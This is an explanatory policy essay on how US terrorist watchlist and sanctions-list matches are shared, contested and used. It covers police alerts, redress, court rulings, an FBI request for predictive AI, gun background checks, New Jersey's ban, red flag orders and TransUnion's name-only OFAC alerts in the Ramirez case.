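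Private organizations also receive watchlist information. The government acknowledged in 2019, during the *Elhady* lawsuit, that it had given more than 1,400 of them access through the FBI's crime database. They included police forces at private universities, hospital security staff and private prisons. All had some connection to law enforcement, so the access did not extend to ordinary employers or landlords. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also uses an online network to send watchlist information to fusion centers and private-sector security officials.

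No single rule defines what a match means for these recipients. A second audit, GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), describes the data as "for screening purposes only" and notes that each agency responds under its own policies and laws. Being on the list does not by itself make anyone ineligible for a benefit. The flag is therefore advisory for most recipients, but actionable at the boarding gate if the person is on the No Fly List. The same suspicion might delay the woman in Texas for twenty minutes at an airport or end her chance of citizenship, depending on which agency is checking.

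### A match at a traffic stop

When an officer stops someone who may be on the watchlist, the officer gets an alert with a phone number for the Threat Screening Center. An analyst there checks whether the person is the one listed. The alert also warns the officer not to tell the person about the possible match.

This phone call is the human review, and it matters because many alerts concern the wrong person. Just Security, citing figures from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reports that about 40% of people the system first marks as possible matches turn out not to match. These are errors in identifying people, separate from any errors about whether the listed person is dangerous.

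Officers do not have to call, though, and many apparently don't. GAO held 26 interviews covering 55 police agencies, fusion centers and other law enforcement bodies in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia. In 12 interviews, officials said that officers did not consistently report possible matches when they should have, while in nine, officials thought that their officers did. The sample was small and not chosen to represent the country, so it can't be used to estimate a national rate. The interviews did provide some plausible reasons for the missed reports. Some officers did not know what the list was for or were busy, and others missed the instructions because the alert was buried among other results on the screen.

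An officer who does not call may let a real suspect drive away without the FBI hearing about it, or may treat someone with a similar name as a terrorist. GAO warned that poorly informed officers might arrest a listed person improperly. In half the interviews, officials doubted that all of their officers were ready for an encounter, and in 16 of them officials had no current training on the list or knew of none. Federal agencies have shared guidance on using the list, last updated in 2023, but it does not specifically apply to state and local police.

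The center's officials told GAO that a call about every alert would overload the phone lines and delay the response to real matches, so they rely on officers to rule out obvious mismatches first. That is reasonable, but it means the specialist sees only the alerts that a patrol officer passes on. The center once had a unit that compared samples of alerts with the calls it received and contacted agencies that had not called. The unit closed about five years ago, partly for lack of money. Eight of the nine fusion centers that GAO interviewed did not track how officers responded either.

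### Getting off the list

Most people on the list never learn that they are on it. The government generally refuses to confirm or deny a listing, because a suspect who knew might destroy evidence or change behavior. That is a serious reason for secrecy during an active investigation, but a weaker one when someone has already concluded from long searches at every airport that they are listed.

People who have trouble traveling can complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent it roughly 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289, about 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Most complaints had other causes, such as random selection for a search. Travelers who suspect they are on the list are therefore usually wrong, but the list's secrecy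 makes it very hard for them to find out.

The government removed 88 of those 289 people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive part of it, and left the status of 171 unchanged. It found that the other 21 had never been on the list. So 97 of the 268 people who were on the list (about 36%) came off or moved down, which is a large share for records that had passed several layers of review.

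The mistaken share of the whole list may be smaller than a third, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain, and some entries were justified when made but went out of date. But an outdated entry does the same harm as a mistaken one, and a process that waits for complaints will miss people who don't suspect they are listed. The oversight board found that the government prioritizes acquiring new information over reviewing old records. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations about nominations and redress, several of them about deadlines. By August, agencies had carried out one of the 24.

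The program also covers only travel problems. Someone who suspects that a listing led to a frozen bank account has no equivalent way to seek redress, according to Just Security. A worker who loses a transportation credential can appeal to the TSA and may get a summary of the damaging information, but the TSA will not confirm that the information came from the watchlist. People who win removal have no guarantee that they won't be relisted for much the same reasons.

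### What the courts decided

The right to an explanation exists mainly because of *Latif v. Holder*, a lawsuit in which 13 US citizens and permanent residents challenged bans on flying. In 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process violated their right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the government takes away a protected liberty. The process had not told them whether they were on the No Fly List or why, so they had no stated reasons to rebut.

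The government then changed its procedure for US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding. They can now learn whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, why, and they can submit evidence in reply. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019 in *Kashem v. Barr*, a later stage of the same case. Only nine people asked for more information in the period that GAO studied. The government moved one of them from the No Fly List to a lower part of the watchlist, and the other eight were still waiting when that period ended.

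*Elhady v. Kable* tested whether similar rights apply to the rest of the watchlist. Twenty-three US citizens complained of long detentions and searches at borders and airports, and of damage to their reputations. A federal judge in Virginia ruled for them in 2019, but the appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021. It held that travel delays and inconvenience did not take away a protected liberty, since the plaintiffs could still travel. The reputation claim failed partly because the government does not publish the list.

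That last argument is awkward because secrecy, which keeps people from contesting their entries, also weakened their claim of public stigma in *Elhady*. Together, the two cases give the clearest procedural rights to people whom a match stops outright. People who are only searched repeatedly, and perhaps lose a credential, get much less, even though the evidence for listing them may be weaker.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a lawsuit over the No Fly List to continue but did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents told him he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant at his mosque. The government later removed him and argued that his lawsuit was over. The court disagreed because the government had promised only not to relist him on the information then available, which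 did not show that it would not do the same thing again.

Reason's *Minority Report* describes the case as a ruling against the FBI, which is true of that procedural question. It also cites *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), in which the plaintiffs made similar allegations about informants, but the court decided only that people could seek money from individual officials under a law protecting religious freedom. If the allegations in these cases are true, agents used a safety measure to pressure people into becoming informants, a form of scope creep that occurred without the flag leaving the FBI.

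### Whether the list makes people safer

The list grew from about 120,000 entries in 2003 to about 2 million some twenty years later, according to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*. The oversight board's January 2025 report gives a figure of more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. The totals probably differ because the larger one counts records, and one person can have several.

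Part of the recent growth comes from a wider definition of terrorism. After the Trump administration designated drug cartels as terrorist organizations, the National Counterterrorism Center added more than 85,000 identities in 2025 to the database that feeds the watchlist, Fox News reported. Officials told the network that their intelligence had kept more than 10,000 people with cartel or gang ties out of the country that year. They counted visa revocations, arrests, deportations and investigations as "denied access". A senior official said fewer than five "traditional terrorists" had tried to enter.

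Those figures cover a program aimed mostly at organized crime, and they don't show how many of the 10,000 would have hurt anyone. They also leave out any deterrent effect. A suspect who expects trouble at the border may never apply for a visa, and prevented attacks are hard to count.

A better, more modest argument for the list is that it lets an officer in a small town learn within minutes that a driver may interest the FBI, and lets the FBI learn where that driver was. When this works well, the driver is only stopped for slightly longer. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, 2,198 state, local and tribal agencies reported at least one confirmed encounter, and such agencies accounted for about 5% of all confirmed encounters. No other system connects so many agencies to a single point of contact. One list with one standard is also easier to audit than a dozen lists with no standard.

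Critics answer that the government has never publicly shown that the list works. Reason notes that the Boston Marathon bombers and the gunman who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had all been on watchlists at some point. But the Orlando case is a poor test of the list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database*, the gunman was reportedly on it while the FBI was investigating him and came off after the FBI closed the investigation. The rules call for removal when agents find no link to terrorism. Keeping everyone who was ever investigated on the list would have kept him there, along with many harmless people.

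There is no public measure of how useful the watchlist is, so officials can cite every encounter as a success and critics can cite every attack as a failure. The government could publish how often a confirmed match led to new evidence, an arrest or a disrupted plot, and how often it led to none of these.

### The turn toward domestic threats

On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It calls for a national strategy to stop criminal conspiracies before they turn violent, which is a legitimate aim, but it also associates such violence with "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and with extreme views on migration, race and gender. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?*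 (2026) argues that the memo treats political speech as a precursor to terrorism. The group adds that the administration's 2026 counterterrorism strategy kept the left-wing categories of earlier documents and dropped the right-wing ones.

The memo could change who is on the list without changing the formal test. In January 2026, GAO still described reasonable suspicion as the general standard. But nominations depend on what agencies investigate, and if agents spend more time on one political movement, they will have files on more of its members, who could then be nominated.

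A foreign connection makes listing even easier. Only the FBI can nominate people with purely domestic links, but other agencies can nominate people tied to a foreign group, and the exceptions category allows some associates to be listed without reasonable suspicion. Reason gives the example of the International Anti-Fascist Defense Fund, a bail fund that the administration has labeled terrorist and that has both supported and received money from US citizens. Faiza Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of foreign ties could turn tools meant for groups like ISIS against the government's critics. In July the State Department hosted representatives of more than 65 countries at a meeting on left-wing terrorism, according to Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page. Donors and protesters could be listed without any change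 in the rules, though none of this proves that any have been.

Some lists may exist outside the system. In January 2026 a masked federal agent in Maine told a woman protesting against immigration enforcement that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Klippenstein then reported, citing two anonymous senior officials, that DHS and the FBI were using more than a dozen secret watchlists, with code names such as Slipstream and Sparta, to track protesters and others. Some of the names seem to refer to tools or data collections rather than lists of suspects. Slipstream stores social media material, and another program, Hummingbird, was built to vet Afghans who wanted to settle in the United States. The size and contents of most of them remain unknown.

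DHS denied it. The UnPopulist's *DHS Is Building Secret Databases of Anti-ICE Protesters* quotes its spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin as saying, "There is NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS." Klippenstein called this a lie. But the denial could be literally true even if much of his report is accurate, because it covers only databases of "domestic terrorists" that DHS itself runs. Klippenstein reports that the FBI officially keeps a list of more than 10,000 domestic terrorists. An official also told him that DHS had begun tracking people under a different label, "aggressive protesters".

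If such lists exist, they lack even the imperfect protections of the main one. Nothing published suggests that adding a name requires the Threat Screening Center's approval, or that a listed protester could learn of the entry and contest it. One of Klippenstein's sources, a senior intelligence official, described officers checking people because of a social media post or attendance at a protest, until the collection "becomes a list itself of criminality". The Privacy Act restricts federal records on how Americans exercise their free-speech rights, but it has an exception for authorized law enforcement activity, and the protection it gives protesters would depend largely on how broadly agencies read that exception.

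### The FBI's request for predictive AI

In March 2026 the FBI asked technology companies for information about AI tools for the Threat Screening Center. The request, which Reason obtained, lists predictive modeling as one of six requirements. The software would compare new data with existing records and look for similarities and patterns. Reason concludes that the center wants help predicting who might be a terrorist.

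The published wording is more ambiguous than that. The FBI's request for information describes a system that would "predict where additional relevant information may be derived" across government databases. That could mean a tool that suggests which other database to search for a name already under review. Such a tool would be useful and fairly modest, and the FBI also wants to automate repetitive manual work. But software that finds people whose records resemble those of listed suspects could just as easily suggest new suspects, and the request does not clearly rule that out. The FBI declined to comment. A request for information is also an early step, well before buying or using a system.

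Reports disagree about which directive the request means when it cites NSPM-7. IBTimes UK's *Trump Pre-Crime AI Plan Would Mine Ordinary Citizen Data To Flag Threats* takes it to be the 2025 memo on domestic terrorism. According to Reason, it more likely refers to a 2017 directive with the same number, which expanded the sharing of watchlist information among agencies. Reason's reading fits better, since the request mentions the directive while explaining whom the center supports. This makes the citation weak evidence that the FBI wants the software for tracking dissent. But the center would still have the software when carrying out the 2025 memo, whatever the original reason for buying it.

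A model trained on the watchlist would also have trouble learning who is dangerous. There are too few attackers to provide many examples, so the model would mostly learn what past nominators found suspicious, including their mistakes. The FBI asks that the data carry a record of its sources, which would help a careful analyst trace a bad suggestion to a bad entry. This record would help less if the software combined several weak records from the same informant, because reviewers at each stage could mistake them for independent confirmation.

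## Watchlist matches in gun background checks

Most people who buy a gun from a licensed dealer in the United States must pass a check through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI has run since November 1998. The check looks for grounds for refusing a sale under federal law, including a felony conviction, unlawful drug use, illegal presence in the country, commitment to a mental institution and some domestic violence orders. Suspected terrorism is not one of these grounds. A watchlist match can therefore make the FBI look harder at a buyer, but it cannot block the sale unless someone finds one of the listed grounds. This rule has kept the flag advisory for more than twenty years, even though ignoring a correct flag could get people killed.

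### What happens after a match

Before February 2004, the staff who ran the checks were not told about watchlist matches, because a match did not affect the result. GAO's *Gun Control and Terrorism* (2005) explains that the Justice Department changed the procedure to catch buyers on the watchlist who also had a disqualifying record. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Watch List Screening and Background Checks for Firearms* describes the procedure.

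The dealer sends the buyer's name, sex, race, date of birth and state of residence. The software searches criminal records, warrants, protection orders and a file of watchlist records. If the buyer's details resemble those of a listed person, the dealer gets the response "delayed", and the sale must wait up to three business days.

NICS staff then try to verify that the buyer is the listed person. They often call the dealer for an address or a driver's license number, which the dealer has no legal duty to give. Once they and the Threat Screening Center have confirmed the match, a counterterrorism unit at FBI headquarters checks whether the Bureau is already investigating the buyer. If it is, the unit asks the field agents on the case whether they know of any legal bar to the sale. If there is no investigation, the FBI generally opens one, as far as its guidelines allow. The unit has 72 hours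 to report back.

If this search finds a legal bar to the sale, NICS denies it, and if it finds none, the sale goes ahead. If the three days pass without an answer, the dealer may hand over the gun. The FBI can keep searching for about three months, and if it finds a bar after the sale, federal agents try to get the gun back.

Confirming each match is very important. In the first five months, the new search produced an estimated 650 possible matches, but only 44 turned out to be the listed person. About 93% were therefore false, far more than the 40% reported for the watchlist as a whole, perhaps because dealers send so few details.

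For a listed buyer with a clean record, the direct effect is a wait of a few days, although an investigation may follow. The buyer can't easily tell whether a watchlist match or an incomplete court record caused the wait, because delays are common. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, a 2019 guide to the system, nearly a fifth of the FBI's checks are delayed but still finish within three business days.

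### How many sales go ahead

From 2004 to 2010, 1,453 background checks matched the watchlist, and 1,321 of those transactions (90.9%) went ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Orlando Nightclub Mass Shooting* extends the count to 2014, with 2,233 matches, of which 2,043 went ahead and 190 were denied, none because of the watchlist entry. By the end of 2015, there had been 2,477 matches, of which 2,265 went ahead, according to GAO figures that PBS reported, which include a few checks for explosives.

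PolitiFact points out that the 244 matches in 2015 were attempted purchases, and one person can make several. Diehm (2016), in *Firearm or explosives background checks involving individuals on the terrorist watchlist*, notes that a programming problem at the FBI left the data for 2011 and 2012 incomplete. The totals leave out private sales, which federal law exempts from the check. They also predate the addition of drug cartels to the government's definition of terrorism, so the current count may be quite different.

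About 8.6% of the matched checks ended in denial, roughly seven times the 1.2% rate for all FBI gun checks. Some of that difference probably comes from the extra searching, and some must come from who is on the list, since most listed people are foreigners and immigration status can bar a purchase. The FBI denied these sales for specific reasons, such as a felony conviction or a fugitive warrant.

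That gives the buyer something definite to disprove. A buyer denied by NICS can ask for the reason, and the agency must answer within five business days and correct the record if it is wrong. Such errors are fairly common because the search relies heavily on names. AmmoLand's *Massie NICS Reporting Bill Would Expose FBI False Gun-Buyer Denials* (2026), from a gun-rights site, cites FBI figures for 2024 showing that buyers filed 19,116 challenges and won 5,463, or about 29%. Mistakes still happen with a fixed list of grounds, but they are much easier to find than mistakes in a secret file.

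### The Terror Gap bills

Many politicians found it absurd that the FBI could identify a suspected terrorist trying to buy a gun and still let the sale go through. In April 2007, President George W. Bush's Justice Department sent Congress a draft law to change this. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator, and Peter King, a Republican congressman, introduced it, and supporters called it the "Terror Gap" bill.

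The bill would have let the Attorney General refuse a sale if the buyer was known, or "appropriately suspected", to have engaged in or supported terrorism, and the Attorney General reasonably believed that the buyer might use the gun in connection with it. A match would not have automatically blocked the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, an account of the 2015 and 2016 debates, says that many news outlets wrongly described such proposals as a ban for everyone on the No Fly List.

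The flag would therefore have remained formally advisory, but the two conditions did not require new evidence. The Attorney General could have relied on the same file used to put the person on the watchlist, adding only a belief about the gun. An attempt to buy one might itself have seemed to support that belief.

A refused buyer could have sued within 60 days, and the government would have had to show that its decision was more likely right than wrong. But the government could have withheld its reasons on national security grounds and given the court summaries or redacted documents. The judge could have read the full file in private but could not have overturned the refusal based on that file alone.

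The bill also had a gap. The Attorney General could have refused a sale without telling the buyer about the terrorism finding. That buyer could then have legally kept any guns already at home and bought more from a private seller in the same state.

Supporters relied mostly on a comparison with air travel. Congressman Chris Van Hollen asked Attorney General Alberto Gonzales whether it made sense to stop someone from boarding a plane when that person could then drive to a shop and buy 20 semiautomatic weapons. At a Senate hearing in 2010, Joseph Lieberman argued that homegrown terrorists who act alone are hard to detect and can kill many people within seconds. The Center for American Progress' *The problem* cites a 2014 Indiana State University study, which found that lone attackers in the United States had moved from bombs to guns since 2001.

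Opponents answered that the Constitution protects gun ownership as an individual right. Senator Lindsey Graham observed that a court convicts a felon after a trial, whereas an investigator or analyst can create a watchlist record on reasonable suspicion. NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, blames the bill's failure on these constitutional problems in *Everytown's Claims and The Facts* (2015). Supporters replied that the bill would have let refused buyers challenge the refusal in court, an option that people harmed by the watchlist in other ways often lack.

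Most people on the watchlist are allowed to fly, which weakens the comparison between buying a gun and flying. A gun rule that copied the air travel rule would have covered only people on the No Fly List.

It is also unclear how many attacks the bill would have stopped. The officer who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 had exchanged emails with an extremist preacher, but he does not seem to have been on the list. The Orlando gunman had been removed from it before he bought his weapons, and he passed his check. There is no published figure for how many of the 2,265 checks that went ahead by 2015 preceded an attack. Even if ten had, refusing all 2,265 would have blocked about 225 harmless purchases for each dangerous one. Some people would accept that to prevent a massacre. But an attacker who was refused might still have bought a gun privately, so a refusal would not always have prevented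 an attack.

An Attorney General with the power to refuse gun sales to listed people might also have come to refuse them routinely. The Congressional Research Service warned that much of the public would blame the Attorney General for letting a listed person buy a gun if that person then carried out a mass shooting. Yet agents sometimes have good reason to let a sale proceed, because they want to see what the suspect does with the gun or who receives it. GAO urged Congress to require written guidelines on when to refuse, and a later version of the bill included them.

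The closest votes came after the Orlando shooting in June 2016. Amendments needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance.

| Proposal | Main test | Role of a court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, December 2015 | The Terror Gap bill's two conditions | Buyer may sue after a refusal | 45 to 54 |
| Feinstein, June 2016 | Attorney General may also consider people on the list in the past five years | Buyer may sue after a refusal | 47 to 53 |
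| Cornyn, June 2016 | Probable cause that the buyer is involved in terrorism | Review during a delay of up to three days | 53 to 47 |
| Collins, June 2016 | Attorney General may refuse people on the No Fly or Selectee lists | Buyer may appeal after a refusal | 52 senators on its side in a test vote |

On June 20, 2016, the Senate rejected amendments by Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican (MPR News, *Senate rejects 4 gun proposals inspired by Orlando attack*, 2016). Feinstein's five-year window would have covered the Orlando gunman and others whom the FBI had cleared. The National Rifle Association supported Cornyn. Before the vote, he said everyone agreed that terrorists should not be able to buy weapons and that the question was how to stop them constitutionally (The Texas Tribune, 2016).

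Cornyn's version protected buyers much better but might have blocked very few sales. Probable cause is the standard for an arrest, so a prosecutor who could meet it in three days could often have charged the suspect instead. The two parties were in effect disagreeing about people whom the FBI suspects but cannot yet arrest, which probably describes most listed buyers with a clean record.

Senator Susan Collins proposed a compromise that would limit the power to the two smaller lists. In the House, Kevin McCarthy proposed telling buyers why they were refused and giving them some form of hearing at or near the time of the refusal, but his bill never reached a vote.

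Congress has since concentrated on other parts of gun policy. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, the most important federal gun law in decades, did not change the watchlist rule. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Cruz later introduced the *Protecting Communities and Preserving the Second Amendment Act of 2025*, named after Grassley's 2016 amendment. Its stated aims include better background-check records and changes in how the courts handle mental illness, but none concerns terrorism.

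### New Jersey's ban

New Jersey adopted a stricter rule than Congress ever seriously considered. Since 2013, state law has barred anyone on the federal watchlist from getting a handgun permit or a firearms identification card. Residents need one of these to buy a gun, so being listed is enough to stop a purchase. Even if the FBI has the same evidence about two listed people, one who lives in Philadelphia can buy a pistol while one who lives across the river in Camden cannot.

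New Jersey gives a refused applicant the right to a court hearing. But the state did not create the watchlist entry, and the federal government generally will not confirm that one exists. A judge may be able to establish that the applicant is a different person with a similar name, but would find it much harder to examine whether the FBI had good grounds for an entry that does refer to the applicant.

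The wording of the law also doesn't distinguish between kinds of watchlist entries. Read literally, it could cover people who are listed as associates of suspects but are not themselves reasonably suspected of anything. A state that uses a federal list also adopts its weaker entries, including any the federal government adds after the state law passes.

### Following people who can legally buy

The background-check system can also be used for surveillance, even if no one loses the right to buy a gun. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring the FBI to destroy records of approved sales within 24 hours and forbidding a national register of gun owners.

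Watchlist matches already weaken that protection. In 2005, Justice Department officials told GAO that NICS information was not for general law enforcement. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist Screening* (2010) describes later FBI guidance that let field offices obtain a matched buyer's address and the gun's make, model and serial number, and share what they learned with other law enforcement agencies. NICS destroys its record of the sale, but the details may remain in an investigator's file.

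For people on the watchlist, this is at least close to the match's purpose of alerting counterterrorism agents. A separate program, NICS monitoring, went further. On September 15, 2026, Senator Cruz asked FBI Director Kash Patel whether the program had tracked purchases by people who could legally buy guns but were suspected of a crime. Patel answered "Yes", according to Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet.

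The details come from Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group that requested the records in 2021. The records describe agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asking the FBI to check every day for purchases by particular people. Monitoring periods lasted 30 to 180 days, and agents could renew them indefinitely without a warrant. Daily checks would presumably let agents see a purchase before the FBI destroyed the record. The group says later documents show that the agencies also used the program to enforce state gun laws, such as California's ban on assault weapons.

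There is a reasonable case for some monitoring, since an agent investigating a suspected gun trafficker would want to know that the suspect had just bought ten pistols. But the law could require the agent to persuade a judge first, as it does for many other kinds of surveillance. Patel's one-word answer confirms that the program existed, but doesn't show how many people it covered or how often it led to a justified arrest.

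Congress recently widened the use of NICS openly. The 2022 law told the Justice Department to let gun businesses use the system to check employees. *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the FBI proposed rules in December 2024 and completed them in October 2026. The checks became available on November 27. This is also a new use of the system, and someone could now lose a job because of a bad record. But the public could read the proposal and object to it, whereas NICS monitoring came to light through a records request.

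### Veterans who need help with their money

A statute that fixes the grounds for refusal offers less protection if an agency can stretch one of those grounds. When the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decides that someone cannot manage their benefits, it appoints a fiduciary to handle the money for them. Since 1998, the VA has reported these beneficiaries to the background-check system. Federal gun regulations treat the VA's decision as a mental health bar because it is a finding that the person cannot manage their own affairs.

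This turns a judgment about money into a gun ban, even if nobody has found the veteran dangerous. By June 2012 the VA had supplied 153,298 entries, 99.3% of the mental health records that federal agencies had sent to the system. Defenders argue that the practice follows the law and protects veterans and the people around them. That is a serious argument where someone is confused or suicidal, but a person who can't keep track of bills can still be safe with a hunting rifle. A veteran who fears losing a gun may also refuse help with money.

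Congress has added protections in stages. A 2007 law required the VA to warn people how the finding would affect their gun rights and to offer a way to get those rights back. In 2016, Congress gave them the right to a hearing before the finding, where they could have a lawyer and present their own medical evidence. A spending law passed in March 2024 barred the VA from using its funds to report these people unless a judge had found them dangerous. But that provision needs regular renewal, and it did not remove the old entries.

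The dispute continued in May 2026, when House Republicans were advancing a permanent change, H.R. 1041. EIN Presswire's *The Leader's Floor Lookout* (2026), which presents the House leadership's case for the bill, describes automatic reporting as current law and says more than 250,000 veterans have lost their gun rights because of it.

### Proof before a judge

More than twenty states have another way to act on a warning before anyone commits a crime. Under an extreme risk protection order, often called a "red flag" order, a judge can temporarily take away someone's guns and forbid them to buy more. The police can ask for an order, and in most of these states family members can too. They must present evidence about the person, such as threats, recent violence or a suicide attempt.

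In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only one side, usually for a few weeks at most. A full hearing follows, where the person can see and answer the evidence. Most states then require clear and convincing evidence of danger, a much higher standard than reasonable suspicion. The final order typically lasts up to a year, and anyone who wants to extend it has to go back to court, but a watchlist entry can stay until an agency decides to remove it.

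An officer who follows up on a watchlist match or a chatbot company's report could show a judge any threats they find, and the order would then be based on those threats.

The procedure works only if someone asks for an order. In 2021 a New York teenager wrote about murder and suicide in a school assignment, and the state police took him to a hospital for evaluation. New York had a red flag law, but nobody sought an order against him. He later bought a rifle legally and killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022.

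The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) supports this kind of procedure, although it concerned a different order. After Zackey Rahimi assaulted his girlfriend, a Texas court found that he posed a credible threat to her physical safety and issued a restraining order against him. Federal law forbids people under such orders to have guns if they had notice and a chance to take part in a hearing. The Court rejected Rahimi's Second Amendment challenge to this ban by eight votes to one, holding that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's physical safety.

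The justices also rejected the government's argument that it could disarm Rahimi simply because he was not a "responsible" citizen. They did not decide whether suspicion of terrorism could ever justify disarming someone, so *Rahimi* does not by itself invalidate New Jersey's law or rule out a new Terror Gap bill. But defenders of either measure could not rely on the features that made *Rahimi* a fairly easy case, above all a judge's finding of danger before the ban began.

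Short emergency orders are harder to judge because the person who loses the guns may not yet have had a chance to speak to the judge. *Blumenthal Wants to Expand Gun Ban to Temporary Restraining Orders* (Edwards, 2026), a critical article on a gun-rights site, reports that in October 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed extending the federal ban to temporary restraining orders. The days after someone first seeks protection can be especially dangerous, so there is a strong reason to act quickly. A ban that lasts only until a prompt hearing would also do far less harm than a longer one if the accusation proved false.

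A further difficulty in terrorism cases is that the best evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message that the FBI does not want to reveal, and a judge who cannot test that evidence has little basis for an order. Agents may then prefer to watch the buyer and let the sale go ahead. That is risky, but if a watchlist entry were enough to block a sale, every listed buyer, including those listed by mistake, would bear the consequences of the government's secrecy.

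## Terrorism alerts in credit reports and bank searches

When a car buyer's name resembles one on the Treasury's sanctions list, the alert can go straight to the dealer, who has to work out whether the customer is a drug trafficker or someone with a similar name. For gun sales, by contrast, federal staff try to confirm an apparent match with the FBI's watchlist before anyone refuses the sale.

The sanctions list also has a different legal effect. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes it, and doing business with anyone on it is generally illegal, so a dealer who knows that a customer is on the list must refuse the sale. But the dealer usually doesn't know whether the customer is the listed person, and the alert is only weak evidence of that.

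### How TransUnion matched names

TransUnion, one of the three largest U.S. credit reporting agencies, began selling sanctions alerts in 2002 as an add-on to its credit reports. The software compared only first and last names with the Treasury's sanctions list, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The alerts were the only information TransUnion matched by name alone, according to an earlier appeals court opinion in the same case, reprinted in the company's *Appendix* (2020). For a tax lien or a bankruptcy, it also checked an address, a birth date or a Social Security number. TransUnion had decided that the alerts were exempt from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

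Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, was the first person to challenge this successfully. In 2005 a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours because TransUnion had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian born in 1971. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. In August 2010 a federal appeals court rejected TransUnion's claim that the Act did not apply and observed that the company could have compared birth dates.

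TransUnion then changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match" and began to require an exact match of first and last names. The share of searches that produced an alert fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. This was an improvement, but it made each alert only slightly more reliable. Suppose one credit applicant in a million is on the sanctions list and the software catches that person. A million searches would have produced 50,000 alerts before the changes and 5,000 after them, with only one correct alert in each case. At trial, the company presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

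UC Berkeley (2021) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that errors from name matching fall disproportionately on people of color. TransUnion's launch material suggests why, since all but one of its 15 sample consumers for testing the product had surnames common among people of Hispanic, Portuguese or Arab descent.

### A car dealer in California

On February 27, 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. They agreed on a car and a price, and the dealer ran a credit check. The salesman then told Ramirez that he could not sell him the car because Ramirez was on a "terrorist list".

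The credit report in the *Joint Appendix* (2021), a collection of evidence from the case, carried the words "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", although TransUnion had supposedly switched to "potential match" three months earlier. Below the alert, the report gave the details of two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera, born in 1964. The customer was Sergio L. Ramirez, born in 1976, so anyone who read the whole page could have seen the mistake. The appendix also includes a separate sanctions check from the same day, under the name of the dealership's company, which found no match.

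The salesman refused Ramirez's request to check again, but offered to sell the car to his wife. After another hour, she bought it in her own name. The car was still going to Ramirez's household, so selling it to her would have done little to keep it from a terrorist. This suggests the dealer was more worried about the name on the paperwork than about what Ramirez might do.

TransUnion then made the error hard to correct. Its staff told Ramirez on the phone that he was not on the list. The credit report it mailed him left out the alert. In a separate letter, TransUnion told him he was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. He canceled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer, who advised him to write to the company. On March 22, just over three weeks after the refusal, TransUnion told him it had removed the alert.

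### Why the warning did not protect him

TransUnion had tried to keep its alerts advisory by contract. A 2010 agreement with a company that resold its reports to car dealers required the dealers to promise not to refuse anyone "based solely" on the alert. "Solely" is a weak safeguard because a dealer can nearly always cite another reason for hesitating. The word also causes trouble in European law on credit scores. TransUnion's current *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) FAQs* describe a stricter rule, under which a business may not treat the alert as a reason to refuse anyone.

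In a 2004 brochure for the credit industry, OFAC warned that name-matching software would inevitably produce many false positives and set out five steps for checking an alert. It also recommended that credit reports describe a name as "similar" to one on the list unless the credit bureau had confirmed a match. The table applies the five steps to Ramirez.

| OFAC's step | Result for Ramirez |
|---|---|
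| Is the alert about the sanctions list, and not some other list? | Yes |
| Is the listed party a person of the same sex? | Yes |
| Does more than one part of the name match? | Yes, "Sergio" and "Ramirez" |
| Do the other details in the full entry agree? | No, the birth dates are 12 and 25 years apart |
| Are there several similarities or exact matches? | No, only the name, so the match is not valid |

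A salesman could have done this in a minute or two, but he had little reason to. The same brochure listed civil penalties of up to $1,075,000 for each violation, and up to 30 years in prison for willful ones. A dealer who wrongly refused a customer risked losing a sale, and in this case he kept the sale anyway. He might in theory have broken his contract with TransUnion, but TransUnion would have had to find out and then punish a paying client.

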